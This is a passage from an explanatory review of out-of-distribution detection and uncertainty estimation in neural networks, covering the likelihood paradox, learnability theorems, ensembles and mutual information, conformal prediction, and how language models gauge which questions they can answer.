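Training rewards a network only for separating the classes in its training data. A network that has to distinguish airplanes, cats and trucks can recognize a cat by any sign that it is an animal, such as fur. It doesn't need to learn what distinguishes a cat's face from a dog's. Li and colleagues trained a network on these three classes, and it was 95% accurate. When they showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost completely with the cats', and Mahalanobis distance detected the dogs with an AUROC of 0.537.

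Even when the features record a difference, it may not affect the output. With two labels, the softmax probabilities depend only on the difference between two logits, which is a weighted sum of the features. With 512 features, this sum varies along only one direction in a 512-dimensional space. The classifier could therefore label a fox "dog" with 99% confidence even if the fox differed from every dog in the other 511 directions.

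A distance score combines all 512 features, so variation in the irrelevant ones can hide a difference in the relevant ones. Suppose the features are independent and each has a standard deviation of 1. An ordinary dog's squared distance from the mean is about 512, with a standard deviation of 32. If foxes differ by 2 in just five features, their average squared distance is 532, well within the normal range for dogs. If someone knew to check only those five features, foxes would be easy to spot, because their average would be 25, while dogs would average 5 with a standard deviation of about 3.

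Li and colleagues measured this effect by using the unfamiliar test images to help choose the directions for Mahalanobis distance, which raised the AUROC by more than 10 percentage points on average. However, the directions that worked best for one collection of unfamiliar images made detection worse on others, so an engineer could not have chosen them in advance.

Li and colleagues also trained a linear classifier to separate familiar from unfamiliar features, to estimate the best any feature-based detector could do. Even with the largest version of DINOv2, it fell more than 5 points short of a perfect AUROC on the new ImageNet categories. They call this error irreducible, which is too strong, because a linear classifier can only draw a flat boundary. It would fail on foxes surrounded by clusters of dogs, whereas a nearest-neighbour score might flag them. A detector trained on the test's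 unfamiliar images will also generally beat one that wasn't, so the gap between the two does not show that distance is the wrong thing to measure, though the overlap between cats and dogs is much stronger evidence for that.

Some of the missing information may survive in earlier layers. *Mysteries of the Deep* (Meza De la Jara, Rodriguez-Opazo and colleagues, 2025) examined seven types of pretrained vision model and found that the final layer was usually the best single layer for detection, but that averaging the scores of several well-chosen layers helped some models. For one version of CLIP, averaging reduced the mean FPR95 from 42% to 31%, although it raised the rate from 37% to 46% on one collection of scenes. Vision transformers trained on labelled images hardly benefited, and the best combination of layers depended on the familiar dataset.

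### Extra classes, outliers and larger models

A network can still miss unfamiliar inputs after the obvious fix of adding a class called "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network on keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of the extra class. The network put bottles and cans in the extra class, but it did badly on hamsters and mice, which are more like porcupines than like cups.

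Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the collections of new categories tested, though not on handwritten digits. It also made the network worse at classifying familiar categories whose appearance had changed. Accuracy on these fell by more than 10%, presumably because the network had learned to be uncertain about anything unusual.

Measuring epistemic uncertainty did not solve the problem either. Li and colleagues estimated it for a classifier of airplanes, dogs and trucks, and found that detection of unfamiliar inputs got worse as they added training data. The extra data only reduced the classifier's uncertainty about the boundaries between its three classes.

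Larger models do better, partly because they were trained on more data. Across 54 models, the AUROC of softmax rose almost in line with ImageNet accuracy until accuracy reached about 75%. Above that, the pretraining data mattered more, and AUROC jumped for models pretrained on ImageNet-21K, the larger collection from which the "unfamiliar" test categories came. All these repairs work best when they supply information about the same unknowns that appear in the test.

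### The likelihood paradox

Generative models seem to avoid the problem because, unlike ordinary classifiers, they learn the distribution of the inputs, P(X). A normalizing flow, for example, converts an image into simple noise through reversible steps, so it can calculate the image's exact likelihood. Unfamiliar images should have a low likelihood.

Detectors that rely on likelihood often miss unfamiliar inputs because their models assign those inputs higher likelihoods than familiar ones. *OOD Detection with immature Models* (2025) shows that Glow, a normalizing flow, does this when trained on CIFAR-10 photographs or celebrities' faces and then given photographs of house numbers. Researchers call this the likelihood paradox. It is most pronounced when the training images are more complex than the unfamiliar ones. It may be less of a problem with tabular data, judging by the title of a 2026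 paper, *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*

Even a perfect model of the training data can assign a higher likelihood to unfamiliar inputs than to familiar ones. Suppose each training example is a list of 1,000 numbers, drawn independently from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The squared length of such a list is about 1,000, give or take 45. Now take unfamiliar lists whose numbers have a standard deviation of only 0.5, so that their squared length is about 250. The log of the likelihood falls by half the squared length, so a typical unfamiliar list scores about 375 higher than a typical training example. The training distribution would almost never produce such a short list, because the region near the centre, where likelihood is highest, is so small.

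One proposed explanation for the paradox is that foreign images have a high likelihood without being typical. A detector could therefore test for typicality, which in the example would mean flagging lists of unusual length. Li and colleagues object that the result depends on which property is tested. The average of the numbers in a list is close to 0 for both kinds of list, so a test based on the average would classify the foreign lists as typical.

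Flaws in the model may also cause these failures. Li and colleagues cite evidence that normalizing flows mainly capture how neighbouring pixels are related, and little of what an image shows. According to *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2024), Lily Zhang and colleagues argued in 2021 that small errors in the estimated likelihood are enough to cause the failures, and rejected the typicality explanation as implausible. These accounts are compatible in principle, since the paradox can occur even with a perfect model and model errors can make it worse.

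Li and colleagues think that better models would not be enough, because likelihood is only half of what a detector needs. By Bayes' rule, the probability that an input *x* is unfamiliar depends on a ratio:

P(*x* | unfamiliar) / P(*x* | familiar)

A generative model estimates only how likely an input is among familiar data, not among unfamiliar data. Suppose familiar and unfamiliar inputs follow bell curves centred on 0 and 2, each with a standard deviation of 1. A perfect model of the familiar data assigns higher suspicion scores to inputs farther from 0 in either direction, which gives an AUROC of about 0.86. A model wrongly centred far below 0 assigns higher scores to larger numbers and gets 0.92, the best possible result. It does better only because the unfamiliar inputs happen to lie mostly above 0, which can't be learned from the familiar data.

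Likelihood also depends on distinctions that may not matter to the user. In another of their examples, a model learns the frequency of 1,000 dog breeds and 10 cat breeds. If cats and dogs are equally common, each dog breed is 100 times rarer than each cat breed, so dogs look far more suspicious than cats, although both are familiar.

Their experiments support this. As they made a model of ImageNet features fit the familiar data less closely, it got steadily better at detecting new categories. A diffusion transformer, a type of image generator, detected photographs of wild species reasonably well but failed on textures. It had never trained on those textures, yet it could often reconstruct them accurately from noisy versions.

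Researchers have tried many corrections, including likelihood ratios and adjustments for the complexity of the input (*A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, 2026). *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection* (Kim, 2026) proposes comparing each input with a store of familiar ones and distorting it more if it is less similar to them, which lowers the likelihood of unfamiliar inputs. The method restores the expected order even when the flow receives only noise instead of the image. This suggests that much of the detection comes from the comparison with stored examples, and relatively little from what the flow has learned about images.

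### When no detector can succeed

If a detector needs to know something about the unknowns, it is natural to ask how much. Fang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Is Out-of-Distribution Detection Learnable?*, studied this mathematically. Their learner sees only familiar examples and then faces a mixture in which a share *α* of the inputs is unfamiliar. The expected loss is

*R* = (1 − *α*) × *R*(familiar) + *α* × *R*(unfamiliar)

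where the two terms on the right are the average losses on each kind of input. Detection is learnable over a set of situations if a single training procedure gets as close as desired to the lowest achievable loss in all of them, given enough familiar examples.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection is not learnable over all possible situations. The difficulty comes from overlap, where the same input could be familiar or unfamiliar. Suppose a detector trained on dogs but not foxes sees blurred pictures that could show either, and each mistake counts as a loss of 1. If a fraction *α* of the pictures are foxes, accepting them all gives an average loss of *α*, and rejecting them all gives 1 − *α*. Accepting is therefore better if 10% are foxes, but rejecting is better if 90% are. The detector can't learn this fraction from a training set without foxes, and collecting more pictures of dogs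 doesn't help.

Ruling out overlap is not enough. Their next theorem covers situations in which no input could be both familiar and unfamiliar, and makes three assumptions about the family of detectors from which the learner chooses:

- For every input, the family contains a detector that rejects it.
- There is no upper limit on how many different inputs a detector in the family can accept.
- The family has a finite VC dimension, which means that there is a limit to how many points it can label in every possible way.

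Detection is still not learnable under these assumptions, even though a finite VC dimension guarantees that ordinary classification can be learned. Standard neural networks of a fixed size have a finite VC dimension. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) extends the negative result to learners that can choose from all possible detectors. For example, however many pictures of dogs a learner has seen, a new picture that falls between two of them could show another dog or something else.

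Restricting the unknowns further can make detection learnable. The most intuitive restriction is a gap of more than some distance *τ* between every unfamiliar input and every familiar one. The learner can then accept whatever lies within *τ* of a training example and reject the rest. It never accepts an unfamiliar input, and its false alarms become rarer with more training examples. This rule is close to the nearest-neighbour score of Sun and colleagues. Fang and colleagues say that score is reliable in the long run when there is such a gap, the input space is bounded and closed, and the familiar classes are themselves learnable.

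Garov and Chaudhuri show that a gap between familiar and unfamiliar inputs is not always necessary. If the two do not overlap, it is enough for the probability density of either group to vary smoothly. If the familiar data also lie within a region of known size, the learner can calculate in advance how many examples it needs.

Fang and colleagues prove that detection is also learnable when familiar and unknown inputs don't overlap, if the number of possible inputs is finite and the network is large enough. Digital images technically meet the first condition, but there are about 10⁷³⁹⁸ possible images of the size used in CIFAR-10, so the result offers little practical assurance. They also prove that, with a finite number of possible familiar distributions, detection is learnable exactly when, for each distribution, a single detector can be nearly optimal on both the familiar data and all the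 unknowns under consideration.

These theorems concern guarantees, so they don't imply that any particular detector will miss foxes. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that detectors work in practice because real data and benchmarks have convenient properties, such as gaps between familiar and unfamiliar inputs. Images very different from the familiar data, such as textures shown to a classifier of animals, plausibly satisfy the gap condition. Images closer to the familiar data may overlap with it, and Fang and colleagues leave open whether detection is learnable in that case. Their 2024 paper proves similar impossibility results for the AUROC, so the problem remains even without a fixed threshold.

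Li and colleagues criticize classifiers and recommend methods that directly estimate the probability that an input comes from a different distribution. The theorems also complicate this critique, because familiar data alone cannot determine that probability. Someone must first specify which other distributions are possible. Li and colleagues are right that classifiers cannot guarantee in general that they will detect unfamiliar inputs, but neither can any other method trained only on familiar data.

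### Does any method win everywhere?

If the best detector depends on the unfamiliar inputs it faces, no score should rank first in every test. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier, 2025) compared 22 scores, half computed from the network's outputs and half from its features. The study used four familiar datasets and two architectures: VGG-13, a convolutional network trained from scratch, and a pretrained vision transformer that the researchers fine-tuned. They trained VGG-13 in three ways, which differed in how the network learned to express confidence, and repeated each training run five times.

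They divided six unfamiliar collections into near, middle and far groups by their distance from the familiar data in CLIP's feature space. Because small differences in rank can be due to chance, they used statistical tests to find the scores that were indistinguishable from the best one. The table shows which scores performed best most often.

| What the score has to catch | VGG-13 | Vision transformer |
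|---|---|---|
| Errors on familiar images | Scores based on softmax probabilities | Scores based on softmax probabilities |
| Near unfamiliar images | Energy, highest logit | No consistent leader |
| Middle group | Energy, similarity to class averages, distance to the decision boundary | Reconstruction error |
| Far unfamiliar images | Similarity to class averages, distance to the decision boundary, a nearest-neighbour score | Mainly scores based on what the main feature directions leave out |

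Reconstruction error measures how poorly the main directions of variation in the training features reproduce an image's features. It was among the best methods for the transformer but rarely for VGG-13, and no method was best in every case.

Which detector works best can also depend on the size of the task. A version of Mahalanobis distance with normalized features beat the original in 93% of comparisons on VGG-13 and 61% on the transformer, but it rarely reached the leading group. In additional tests on ImageNet, a larger task, it ranked first in 34% of cases, more often than any other score.

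Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier also cite a study in which Krumpl and colleagues tested 21 detectors on 56 ImageNet classifiers. The classifiers shared the same architecture and differed only in their training recipe. No detector was best for every recipe, so an engineer who changes the recipe may need to change the detector too.

Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier tried to predict the right detector without any unfamiliar data. They used measurements of neural collapse, the tendency of a well-trained network to bunch the features of each class tightly around their average. They learned the relationship on VGG-13 and used it to pick a shortlist of about eight scores for ResNet-18, another convolutional network. They then measured how far the best score on the shortlist fell short of the best of all 22. This shortfall was 55% smaller for near images and 80% smaller for far ones than the shortfall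 from always using the strongest single score. The comparison favors the shortlist because it assumes someone can find the best score on it, but random shortlists of the same size did worse. On ImageNet models and fine-tuned transformers, however, random shortlists did about as well.

### What should a detector catch?

Some of the disagreement about detectors is over what they should detect. Practical systems do not face every possible distribution. A camera on a factory line, for example, sees a limited range of objects, and its software needs to catch only the inputs on which it would fail. On this view, the impossibility theorems describe a task that no practical system faces, and accepting an unfamiliar image is harmless if the software's answer is right.

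Li and colleagues partly agree, noting that users often want a classifier to cope with noisy images or scans from a different hospital, and that designers deliberately make networks insensitive to such changes. *Handling Out-of-Distribution Data* (Tamang, Bouadjenek and colleagues, 2025) likewise argues that a model should generalize to covariate shift and reject semantic shift. A test that rewards a detector for flagging both kinds of shift works against the goal of generalizing to covariate shift.

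Consider 100 photographs shown to the cat-dog classifier. Eighty are ordinary, and it gets 4 of them wrong. Ten show dogs at night, and it gets 1 wrong. The last ten show foxes, and it gets them all wrong. There are two monitors, each of which withholds 20 answers:

- Monitor A withholds all the night photographs and foxes. It detects novelty perfectly, but 4 of the 80 remaining answers are wrong.
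- Monitor B withholds the foxes, the misread night photograph, 3 of the misread ordinary photographs and 6 correct answers on ordinary photographs. It catches only 11 of the 20 unfamiliar images, but just 1 of the 80 remaining answers is wrong.

A would score higher on a novelty benchmark, but almost any user would prefer B. This supports Guérin and colleagues' argument that testers should score a monitor on the errors it catches. Testers can do this by ranking inputs by confidence and measuring the error rate among the answers kept at each level of coverage. Averaging these error rates over all levels gives the area under the risk-coverage curve, which requires no threshold.

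Which method looks best can depend on what the detector is meant to catch. Claros-Olivares and Brockmeier cite one medical-imaging benchmark in which no score beat plain softmax across all sources of failure, and another, designed for unfamiliar inputs, in which feature-based scores did best.

Error counts depend on the mix of inputs, so a benchmark should use realistic proportions of familiar, changed and new inputs and report results for each separately. Its labels need checking too. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) found that a widely used benchmark included a class from the training data in its "unfamiliar" set. Removing that class raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911.

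The assumption that the unknowns are limited also needs its own test. That assumption is reasonable for a factory camera, but Li and colleagues give autonomous driving as a case where the unfamiliar objects are different each time. A benchmark for such a system should include kinds of objects that nobody used to design or tune the detector, and should add new kinds once engineers start tuning detectors to the old ones.

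## How can a system measure its own doubt, and what can it guarantee?

A limited training set rarely determines a single correct network. Many settings of the weights, the adjustable numbers inside a network, fit the same photographs of cats and dogs about equally well, but networks with different settings may disagree about a fox. A score from one trained network can't show this disagreement, so an engineer can run the same input through several plausible networks and measure how much their answers differ.

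### Several plausible models

A Bayesian neural network replaces each weight with a probability distribution. Instead of the fixed value 0.7, a weight might have a mean of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 0.2. To make a prediction, the system draws a value for every weight, runs the input through the network, repeats this with new draws, and averages the predicted probabilities. In principle, Bayes' rule determines the distributions, giving more probability to weights that explain the training data well. As Toure and Stephens explain in *Singular Bayesian Neural Networks* (2026), nobody can calculate these distributions exactly for a neural network. The usual approximation learns a mean and a standard deviation for each weight, which doubles the number of parameters, and treats the weights as independent even if they are correlated.

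Monte Carlo dropout takes less computation. Many networks already use dropout during training, which switches off random units at each step so that the network doesn't rely too heavily on any one of them. Engineers normally turn dropout off after training. If they leave it on, each pass uses a different random subset of units, so 30 passes on the same input give 30 slightly different predictions from one trained network.

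The most direct way to measure a system's doubt is a deep ensemble, in which an engineer trains the same network several times from different random starting weights and averages the outputs. *Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) ranks ensembles among the best methods for estimating uncertainty, but notes that critics object to their memory use and weak theoretical basis. A few training runs may not produce a representative sample of all the networks that fit the data.

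### Splitting the uncertainty in two

All three methods produce a list of predictions, one for each member. The standard way to analyse the list uses entropy, which measures the uncertainty of a set of probabilities in bits:

H = −Σ *p* × log₂ *p*

A 50/50 prediction has an entropy of 1 bit, and a 99/1 prediction has 0.08 bits. For any group of members,

entropy of the average prediction = average entropy of the members + mutual information

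*Ensemble-based Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains the usual interpretation. If we assume that a particular ensemble member is right, we have no doubt about which model to use, so any entropy in its prediction must be aleatoric. We don't know which member is right, so we average this entropy over all of them. Subtracting that average from the total entropy leaves the mutual information, which measures how much we would learn about the label, on average, by finding out which member is right. Researchers read it as epistemic uncertainty.

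Here are four cases with two members each:

| Probability of "dog" from each member | Total entropy | Average member entropy | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% and 50% | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| 100% and 0% | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |
| 90% and 10% | 1 bit | 0.47 bits | 0.53 bits |
| 99% and 99% | 0.08 bits | 0.08 bits | 0 bits |

In the first case, every member predicts about 50/50, treating the picture as ambiguous. In the second, each member's prediction is certain, but the predictions conflict. The average is 50/50 both times, so no score computed from it can distinguish the two cases.

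The last row could be the fox. Both members call it a dog with 99% confidence, so the mutual information is zero. This can easily happen, because the members learned from the same photographs and may all rely on the same features. Disagreement reveals an unfamiliar input only if the input makes the members disagree. (Semantic entropy, a method for language models, applies entropy to the meanings of several sampled answers.)

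### Does mutual information measure ignorance?

Mutual information has worked well in practice. *Deep Ensembles for Epistemic Uncertainty* (2025) cites successes in detecting unfamiliar inputs and errors, and in active learning, where a system picks the examples that people should label next. These successes don't establish that it measures ignorance, and *Quantifying Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (2022) argues that it instead measures how far the members diverge.

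Suppose a learner knows nothing about a coin and considers every chance of heads from 0% to 100% equally plausible. Its mutual information is only 0.28 bits. A second learner has ruled out everything except a coin that always lands heads and one that always lands tails, which it considers equally plausible. It knows far more than the first learner, but its mutual information is 1 bit, the maximum.

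*An Isotropic Approach to Efficient Uncertainty Quantification with Gradient Norms* (2026) lists other defects, including that the measure changes when all the predictions shift by the same amount. Two members that give "dog" 40% and 60% have a mutual information of 0.03 bits. Two that give it 0% and 20% are just as far apart, but have 0.11 bits. The paper therefore uses variance, calculated separately for each label. If *p* is a member's probability for the label and *p̄* is the average over members, then

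*p̄*(1 − *p̄*) = average of *p*(1 − *p*) + variance of *p*

The last term represents epistemic uncertainty, and it is 0.01 for both pairs.

Even with a better formula, the estimates can still be wrong. De Jong, Sburlea and Valdenegro-Toro (2026) conclude in *Uncertainty Quantification in Machine Learning for Biosignal Applications* that current methods cannot adequately separate the two kinds of uncertainty in classification. Estimates of the two tend to rise and fall together, and the methods fail to detect epistemic uncertainty when the data are very ambiguous.

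The two kinds of uncertainty call for different responses. If a heart recording is too noisy to interpret, a new recording might help, but a second doctor reading the same one won't. If the recording is clear but unlike the training data, a doctor may well be able to read it. De Jong and colleagues consider it infeasible, with current methods, to choose between these responses based on the estimated type of uncertainty.

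An uncertainty estimate can also rank cases well while its values are badly wrong. *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) tracked both properties in models of atomic systems. As training on high-quality data continued, the estimates got better at ranking unfamiliar cases by error and then levelled off, while the calibration of the aleatoric part got worse. Calibration worsened faster in models first trained on lower-quality data. Their calibration error on unfamiliar systems reached about 80 within 100 passes through the data, compared with about 14 after 300 passes for models without that earlier training.

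### Muscle signals

Using more models does not always improve uncertainty estimates. In *Uncertainty-Aware Single-Channel Surface EMG Classification for Low-Resource Hand Gesture Recognition*, Aydoğan and Cantürk (2026) tried to recognize four hand gestures and a resting hand from one electrode on the forearm. They had usable recordings from 83 people and tested the classifier on each person after training it on the other 82. It was right 51% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing.

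They then let the classifier abstain on the least certain half of each person's signal. Accuracy rose to 68% whether certainty was measured with a three-member ensemble, 30 passes of dropout, or the softmax confidence of a single network. The single network was also the best calibrated. Its confidence differed from its accuracy by 2.4 percentage points on average, compared with 13.3 for the ensemble and 16.3 for dropout, both of which were underconfident. A fourth method, evidential deep learning, trains one network to output an amount of evidence for each label. It tended to be more certain about the cases it got wrong, so abstaining reduced its accuracy to 40%.

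Even the rise from 51% to 68% is less useful than it sounds, because the dropout version kept 97.5% of the signal from resting hands, which it almost always labelled correctly, and withheld most of the actual gestures. Without the resting hands, accuracy rose only from 39.5% to 46.5%, so a prosthetic hand that used this rule would be reliable mainly when at rest.

Aydoğan and Cantürk also checked whether the classifier was more uncertain about the people it classified less accurately. For both dropout and the ensemble, the correlation between the classifier's average uncertainty about a person and its accuracy for that person was −0.142, which accounts for about 2% of the variation between people. When they repeated the dropout procedure on NinaPro DB2, a public dataset recorded with different equipment, the correlation was +0.047. Uncertainty there averaged about 0.92 on a scale from 0 to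 1, so the classifier was close to maximally uncertain about everyone. Uncertainty therefore barely ranked people by difficulty in the first dataset and clearly failed to do so in the second.

A confidence threshold set on training data can make a system answer much less often than expected on new people. Aydoğan and Cantürk set a threshold that half of the training signal exceeded, but only 27.5% of the signal from new people exceeded it. The answers above the threshold were 92% accurate.

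### Split conformal prediction

Conformal prediction sets thresholds in a way that comes with a guarantee. Instead of one label, it outputs a set of labels that contains the true one at least, say, 90% of the time. The split version works as follows:

1. The engineer trains a classifier and sets aside some labelled cases that it did not train on, here 99. These are the calibration cases.
2. Each calibration case gets a score, such as 1 minus the probability that the classifier gave to the true label. A high score means that the classifier considered the truth unlikely.
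3. The engineer chooses a tolerated error *α*, here 10%, and calculates *k* = (*n* + 1) × (1 − *α*), rounded up if necessary. With *n* = 99, *k* is 100 × 0.9 = 90.
4. The 90th smallest of the 99 scores becomes the cutoff.
5. For a new input, the system scores every possible label in the same way and outputs all those at or below the cutoff.

The guarantee is that

P(true label is in the set) ≥ 1 − *α*

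This probability is the coverage, in the conformal sense of the word. To see why it holds, add the new case's score for its true label to the 99 calibration scores. If the new case comes from the same source, its score is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions from smallest to largest. The set misses the true label only if the score is in one of the top ten positions, which has a 10% chance. (Ties can only make a miss less likely.)

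This argument holds even if the classifier is poor and its probabilities are uncalibrated. De Jong and colleagues note that a poor score still gives the promised coverage, but the sets may contain many labels every time.

Suppose the cutoff for the cat-dog classifier is 0.7, so a set contains every label with a probability of at least 30%. A photograph with 95% for "dog" gets the set {dog}, and one with 60% for "dog" gets {cat, dog}. The fox, with 99% for "dog", gets {dog}. No set can contain the right label for a fox, because the only labels are "cat" and "dog". The guarantee doesn't cover foxes, because the calibration cases included none.

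The guarantee is also an average over all cases. If 90% of the photographs show dogs and the rest show cats, the sets could contain the correct label for 95% of the dogs but only 45% of the cats and still reach 90% overall. The guarantee also averages over possible calibration sets, so a system's actual coverage can differ from 90%. It will typically be within about 3 percentage points with 99 calibration cases, and within 0.3 points with 9,999.

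Engineers can use the same recipe to set the threshold of a novelty detector. *PathoSafe* (He, Hou and colleagues, 2026) does this for a cheap microscope used to look for malaria in blood samples. Its detector takes up only 816 bytes and uses a compressed version of Mahalanobis distance. With *α* at 5%, the recipe is meant to let at least 95% of familiar cells through. This limits false alarms, but it does not guarantee how many unfamiliar cells the detector will catch.

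### Exchangeability

The argument about the 100 positions relies on the calibration cases and the new case being exchangeable, meaning that reordering them would not change the probability of the data. Independent draws from a single source are exchangeable, but cases from two different hospitals generally are not, because the hospital a case came from helps predict its score.

Suppose a new hospital has a blurrier scanner, and the true label's score exceeds the old cutoff in 25% of its cases. Coverage there is 75%, not the 90% stated in the software's documentation. The engineer could recalculate the cutoff using labelled cases from the new hospital, but someone first has to notice that the images have changed.

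He and colleagues therefore claim no guaranteed coverage outside the source of their calibration data, and report only test results there. The threshold flagged 92.6% of cells from another site, which contained a different species of malaria parasite, and 84.3% of images of parasite eggs. These are good results, but they could be quite different at a third site.

### Cells from the same slide

Exchangeability can also fail within a single dataset. The malaria dataset that He and colleagues used consists of images of individual cells, which come from only about 200 patients' slides. Cells on the same slide share staining and lighting, so one slide that is hard for the classifier can produce a hundred errors. The calibration data contained 3,605 cells from 30 slides.

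To find out how much this matters, He and colleagues degraded cell images with noise and blur, then restored them with software. They calculated a different kind of guarantee, an upper limit on how often the malaria classifier would be wrong on the restored images. The limit was 5.4%, with 95% confidence, when they treated every cell as independent, but 25.2% when they treated each slide as a single observation.

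They then divided the slides in 200 different ways and checked whether each limit held. The cell-based limit held in 40 of the 200 tests, although it should have held in about 190. The slide-based limit held in all 200. These tests reused the same small pool of slides, so they don't show how the limit would do on new patients.

The size of the gap follows from how such limits work. The simplest one, Hoeffding's bound, adds a safety margin to the observed error rate:

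margin = √[ln(1/*δ*) / (2*n*)]

Here *n* is the number of independent observations and *δ* is the accepted chance that the limit is wrong. He and colleagues set *δ* to 0.0125 by dividing 5% equally among the four restoration methods they were comparing. With *n* = 3,605, the margin is 2.5 percentage points, and with *n* = 30 it is 27 points. They used a tighter bound, but it depends on *n* in much the same way.

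The data contain as much information as somewhere between 30 and 3,605 independent observations. If each slide has *m* cells and the correlation between cells on a slide is *ρ*, then *n* cells provide about as much information as *n* / [1 + (*m* − 1)*ρ*] independent ones. With 120 cells per slide and a correlation of only 0.1, 3,600 cells are equivalent to about 280 independent cells.

The choice of unit changed the conclusion. Without restoration, the classifier mislabelled 23.9% of the degraded images, so a limit of 5.4% would guarantee that restoration helps. The slide-based limit does not, because it averaged 26.6% over three training runs. Restoration very probably does help, since the observed error rate after it was about 6%, but 30 slides are too few to guarantee it. He and colleagues calculate that 38 would be enough.

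The novelty threshold was less affected. Across the 200 divisions, an average of 95.0% of familiar cells passed, as intended. The share was below 95% in 98 divisions, which is unsurprising because this kind of guarantee applies only to the average. But the cells are not exchangeable, so He and colleagues present the 95% as a measurement rather than a guarantee.

### Random noise before training

The methods described so far measure or adjust a network's confidence after training. Cheon and Paik (2024), in *Pretraining with random noise for uncertainty calibration*, trace overconfidence to the random weights from which training normally starts. They found that networks with these weights give confident answers before they have learned anything.

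Their remedy is to warm up the network on meaningless data. Each input is random noise the size of a CIFAR-10 photograph, and its label is one of the ten categories, picked at random. Both change at every step, so the network can learn only that the label is unpredictable. Its average loss is lowest when it gives each label a probability of 10%. That loss is 2.30 on the usual logarithmic scale, compared with 4.15 for giving one label 91% and the others 1% each. The warm-up therefore pushes the network towards equal probabilities before it trains on real photographs as usual.

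Cheon and Paik tried this on networks with two to six layers. With six layers and 4,000 training photographs, average confidence was no longer measurably different from accuracy. Calibration improved for every combination of depth and training-set size, most of all for deep networks trained on little data. The networks were also less confident about pictures of house numbers, which made those pictures easier to detect as unfamiliar.

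The method resembles outlier exposure, but it uses noise as the outliers and introduces them before ordinary training. This resemblance makes the results more believable because plain noise also improved detection in Du's comparison of outlier sources. But the networks were tiny by current standards, and Cheon and Paik acknowledge that they did not test the method on standard benchmarks or in real applications.

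*Nature Machine Intelligence* published the research on April 9, 2026, as *Brain-inspired warm-up training with random noise for uncertainty calibration*. In the announcement *AI Learns to Say “I’m Not Sure”* (2026), the researchers' university, KAIST, says it expects the technique to be useful for nearly all deep-learning models and links initial overconfidence to hallucination. The 2024 experiments tested neither idea because they used only small image classifiers.

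Many engineers start from a pretrained network instead of random weights. *Using Pre-Training Can Improve Model Robustness and Uncertainty* (2019) found that ordinary pretraining at least halved calibration error on every dataset tested. A noise warm-up would have to improve on that to be worth adding to large models.

### Cheaper Bayesian networks

In a paper at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, Toure and Stephens reduce the number of probability distributions a Bayesian network has to learn. A layer's weights form a table with *m* rows and *n* columns. They replace this table with the product of two narrow ones, one with *m* rows and the other with *n*, each with only *r* columns. The network learns distributions for the entries of the narrow tables, so the number of distributions falls from *mn* to *r*(*m* + *n*), or from 131,072 to 12,288 for a layer of 256 by 512 weights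 with *r* = 16. Weights in the full table share entries of the narrow ones, so they vary together, which the usual approximation doesn't allow.

They compared this network with a five-member ensemble on three tasks:

| Task and measure | Low-rank Bayesian network | Five-member ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Intensive care: AUROC for predicting death | 0.895 | 0.929 |
| Intensive care: AUROC for detecting newborns, after training on adults | 0.802 | 0.738 |
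| Beijing air pollution: true values inside the predicted range | 79% | 31% |
| Beijing air pollution: AUROC for detecting data from Guangzhou | 0.710 | 0.730 |
| Film reviews: accuracy | 80.6% | 82.5% |
| Film reviews: AUROC for detecting news articles | 0.640 | 0.657 |

The ensemble made better predictions on all three tasks, but neither method was consistently better at detecting unfamiliar data. The Bayesian network's clearest advantage was that its ranges for air pollution reflected its uncertainty more accurately. Both methods were poor at telling news articles from film reviews, which almost any reader could do easily.

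On film reviews, the Bayesian network had 1.5 million parameters and the ensemble had 49.6 million, a factor of 33. A single ordinary network had 9.9 million, so most of the saving comes from storing one network instead of five and using narrow tables instead of full ones. Training took 8 minutes instead of 65, but peak memory in a controlled test fell only by about half.

Toure suggests in McGill University's *McGill researchers develop a more efficient way to identify when AI responses…* (2026) that the results could make uncertainty estimates practical even for today's large systems. But the largest network in these comparisons was a four-layer transformer, so it is still unknown how well the method works on models with billions of parameters.

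## Can a language model tell which questions it can answer?

A cat-dog classifier's training data contains no foxes, but a language model's training data probably mentions foxes thousands of times, along with most other subjects people write about. Few questions look unlike that data. When the model can't answer one, it is usually missing a particular fact. For example, it may have learned when a large city's railway station opened but not when a nearby village's did. The two questions differ only in a place name, so a detector that looks for unusual inputs would treat both as ordinary.

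*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II?* (2026) tests four kinds of missing fact: details about something invented, events after the model's training data ends, obscure facts, and values that the testers removed from a document. An earlier dataset, SelfAware, used questions that nobody can answer, such as speculative ones. Such questions are probably easier to recognize, because their wording often shows that they have no known answer.

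*Don't Hallucinate, Abstain* (Feng, Shi and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three definitions of "not knowing": the fact is missing from the training data, the fact is missing from the model's parameters, or the model's answer is wrong. The paper uses the third because users see answers and not parameters. Most of the tests below also use this definition, which counts a lucky guess as knowledge.

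### Token probabilities, self-evaluation and stated confidence

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or parts of words, and computes a probability for each possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it chose gives the probability of the whole answer. If an answer has two tokens with probabilities of 90% and 80%, its probability is 72%.

However, this number describes only one wording of an answer. If a model gives 40% to "1850", 35% to "In 1850" and 15% to "It opened in 1850", it has put 90% of its probability on one year, but no single wording has more than 40%.

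Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) avoided this problem in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know* by having the model evaluate its own answer. The model first proposes an answer, and the researchers then ask it whether that answer is true or false. They use the probability it assigns to "True" as the score, called P(True). Larger models were well calibrated on multiple-choice and true-or-false questions in the right format, and P(True) gave encouraging results on open-ended ones. It worked better when the model saw many of its own sampled answers before judging one of them.

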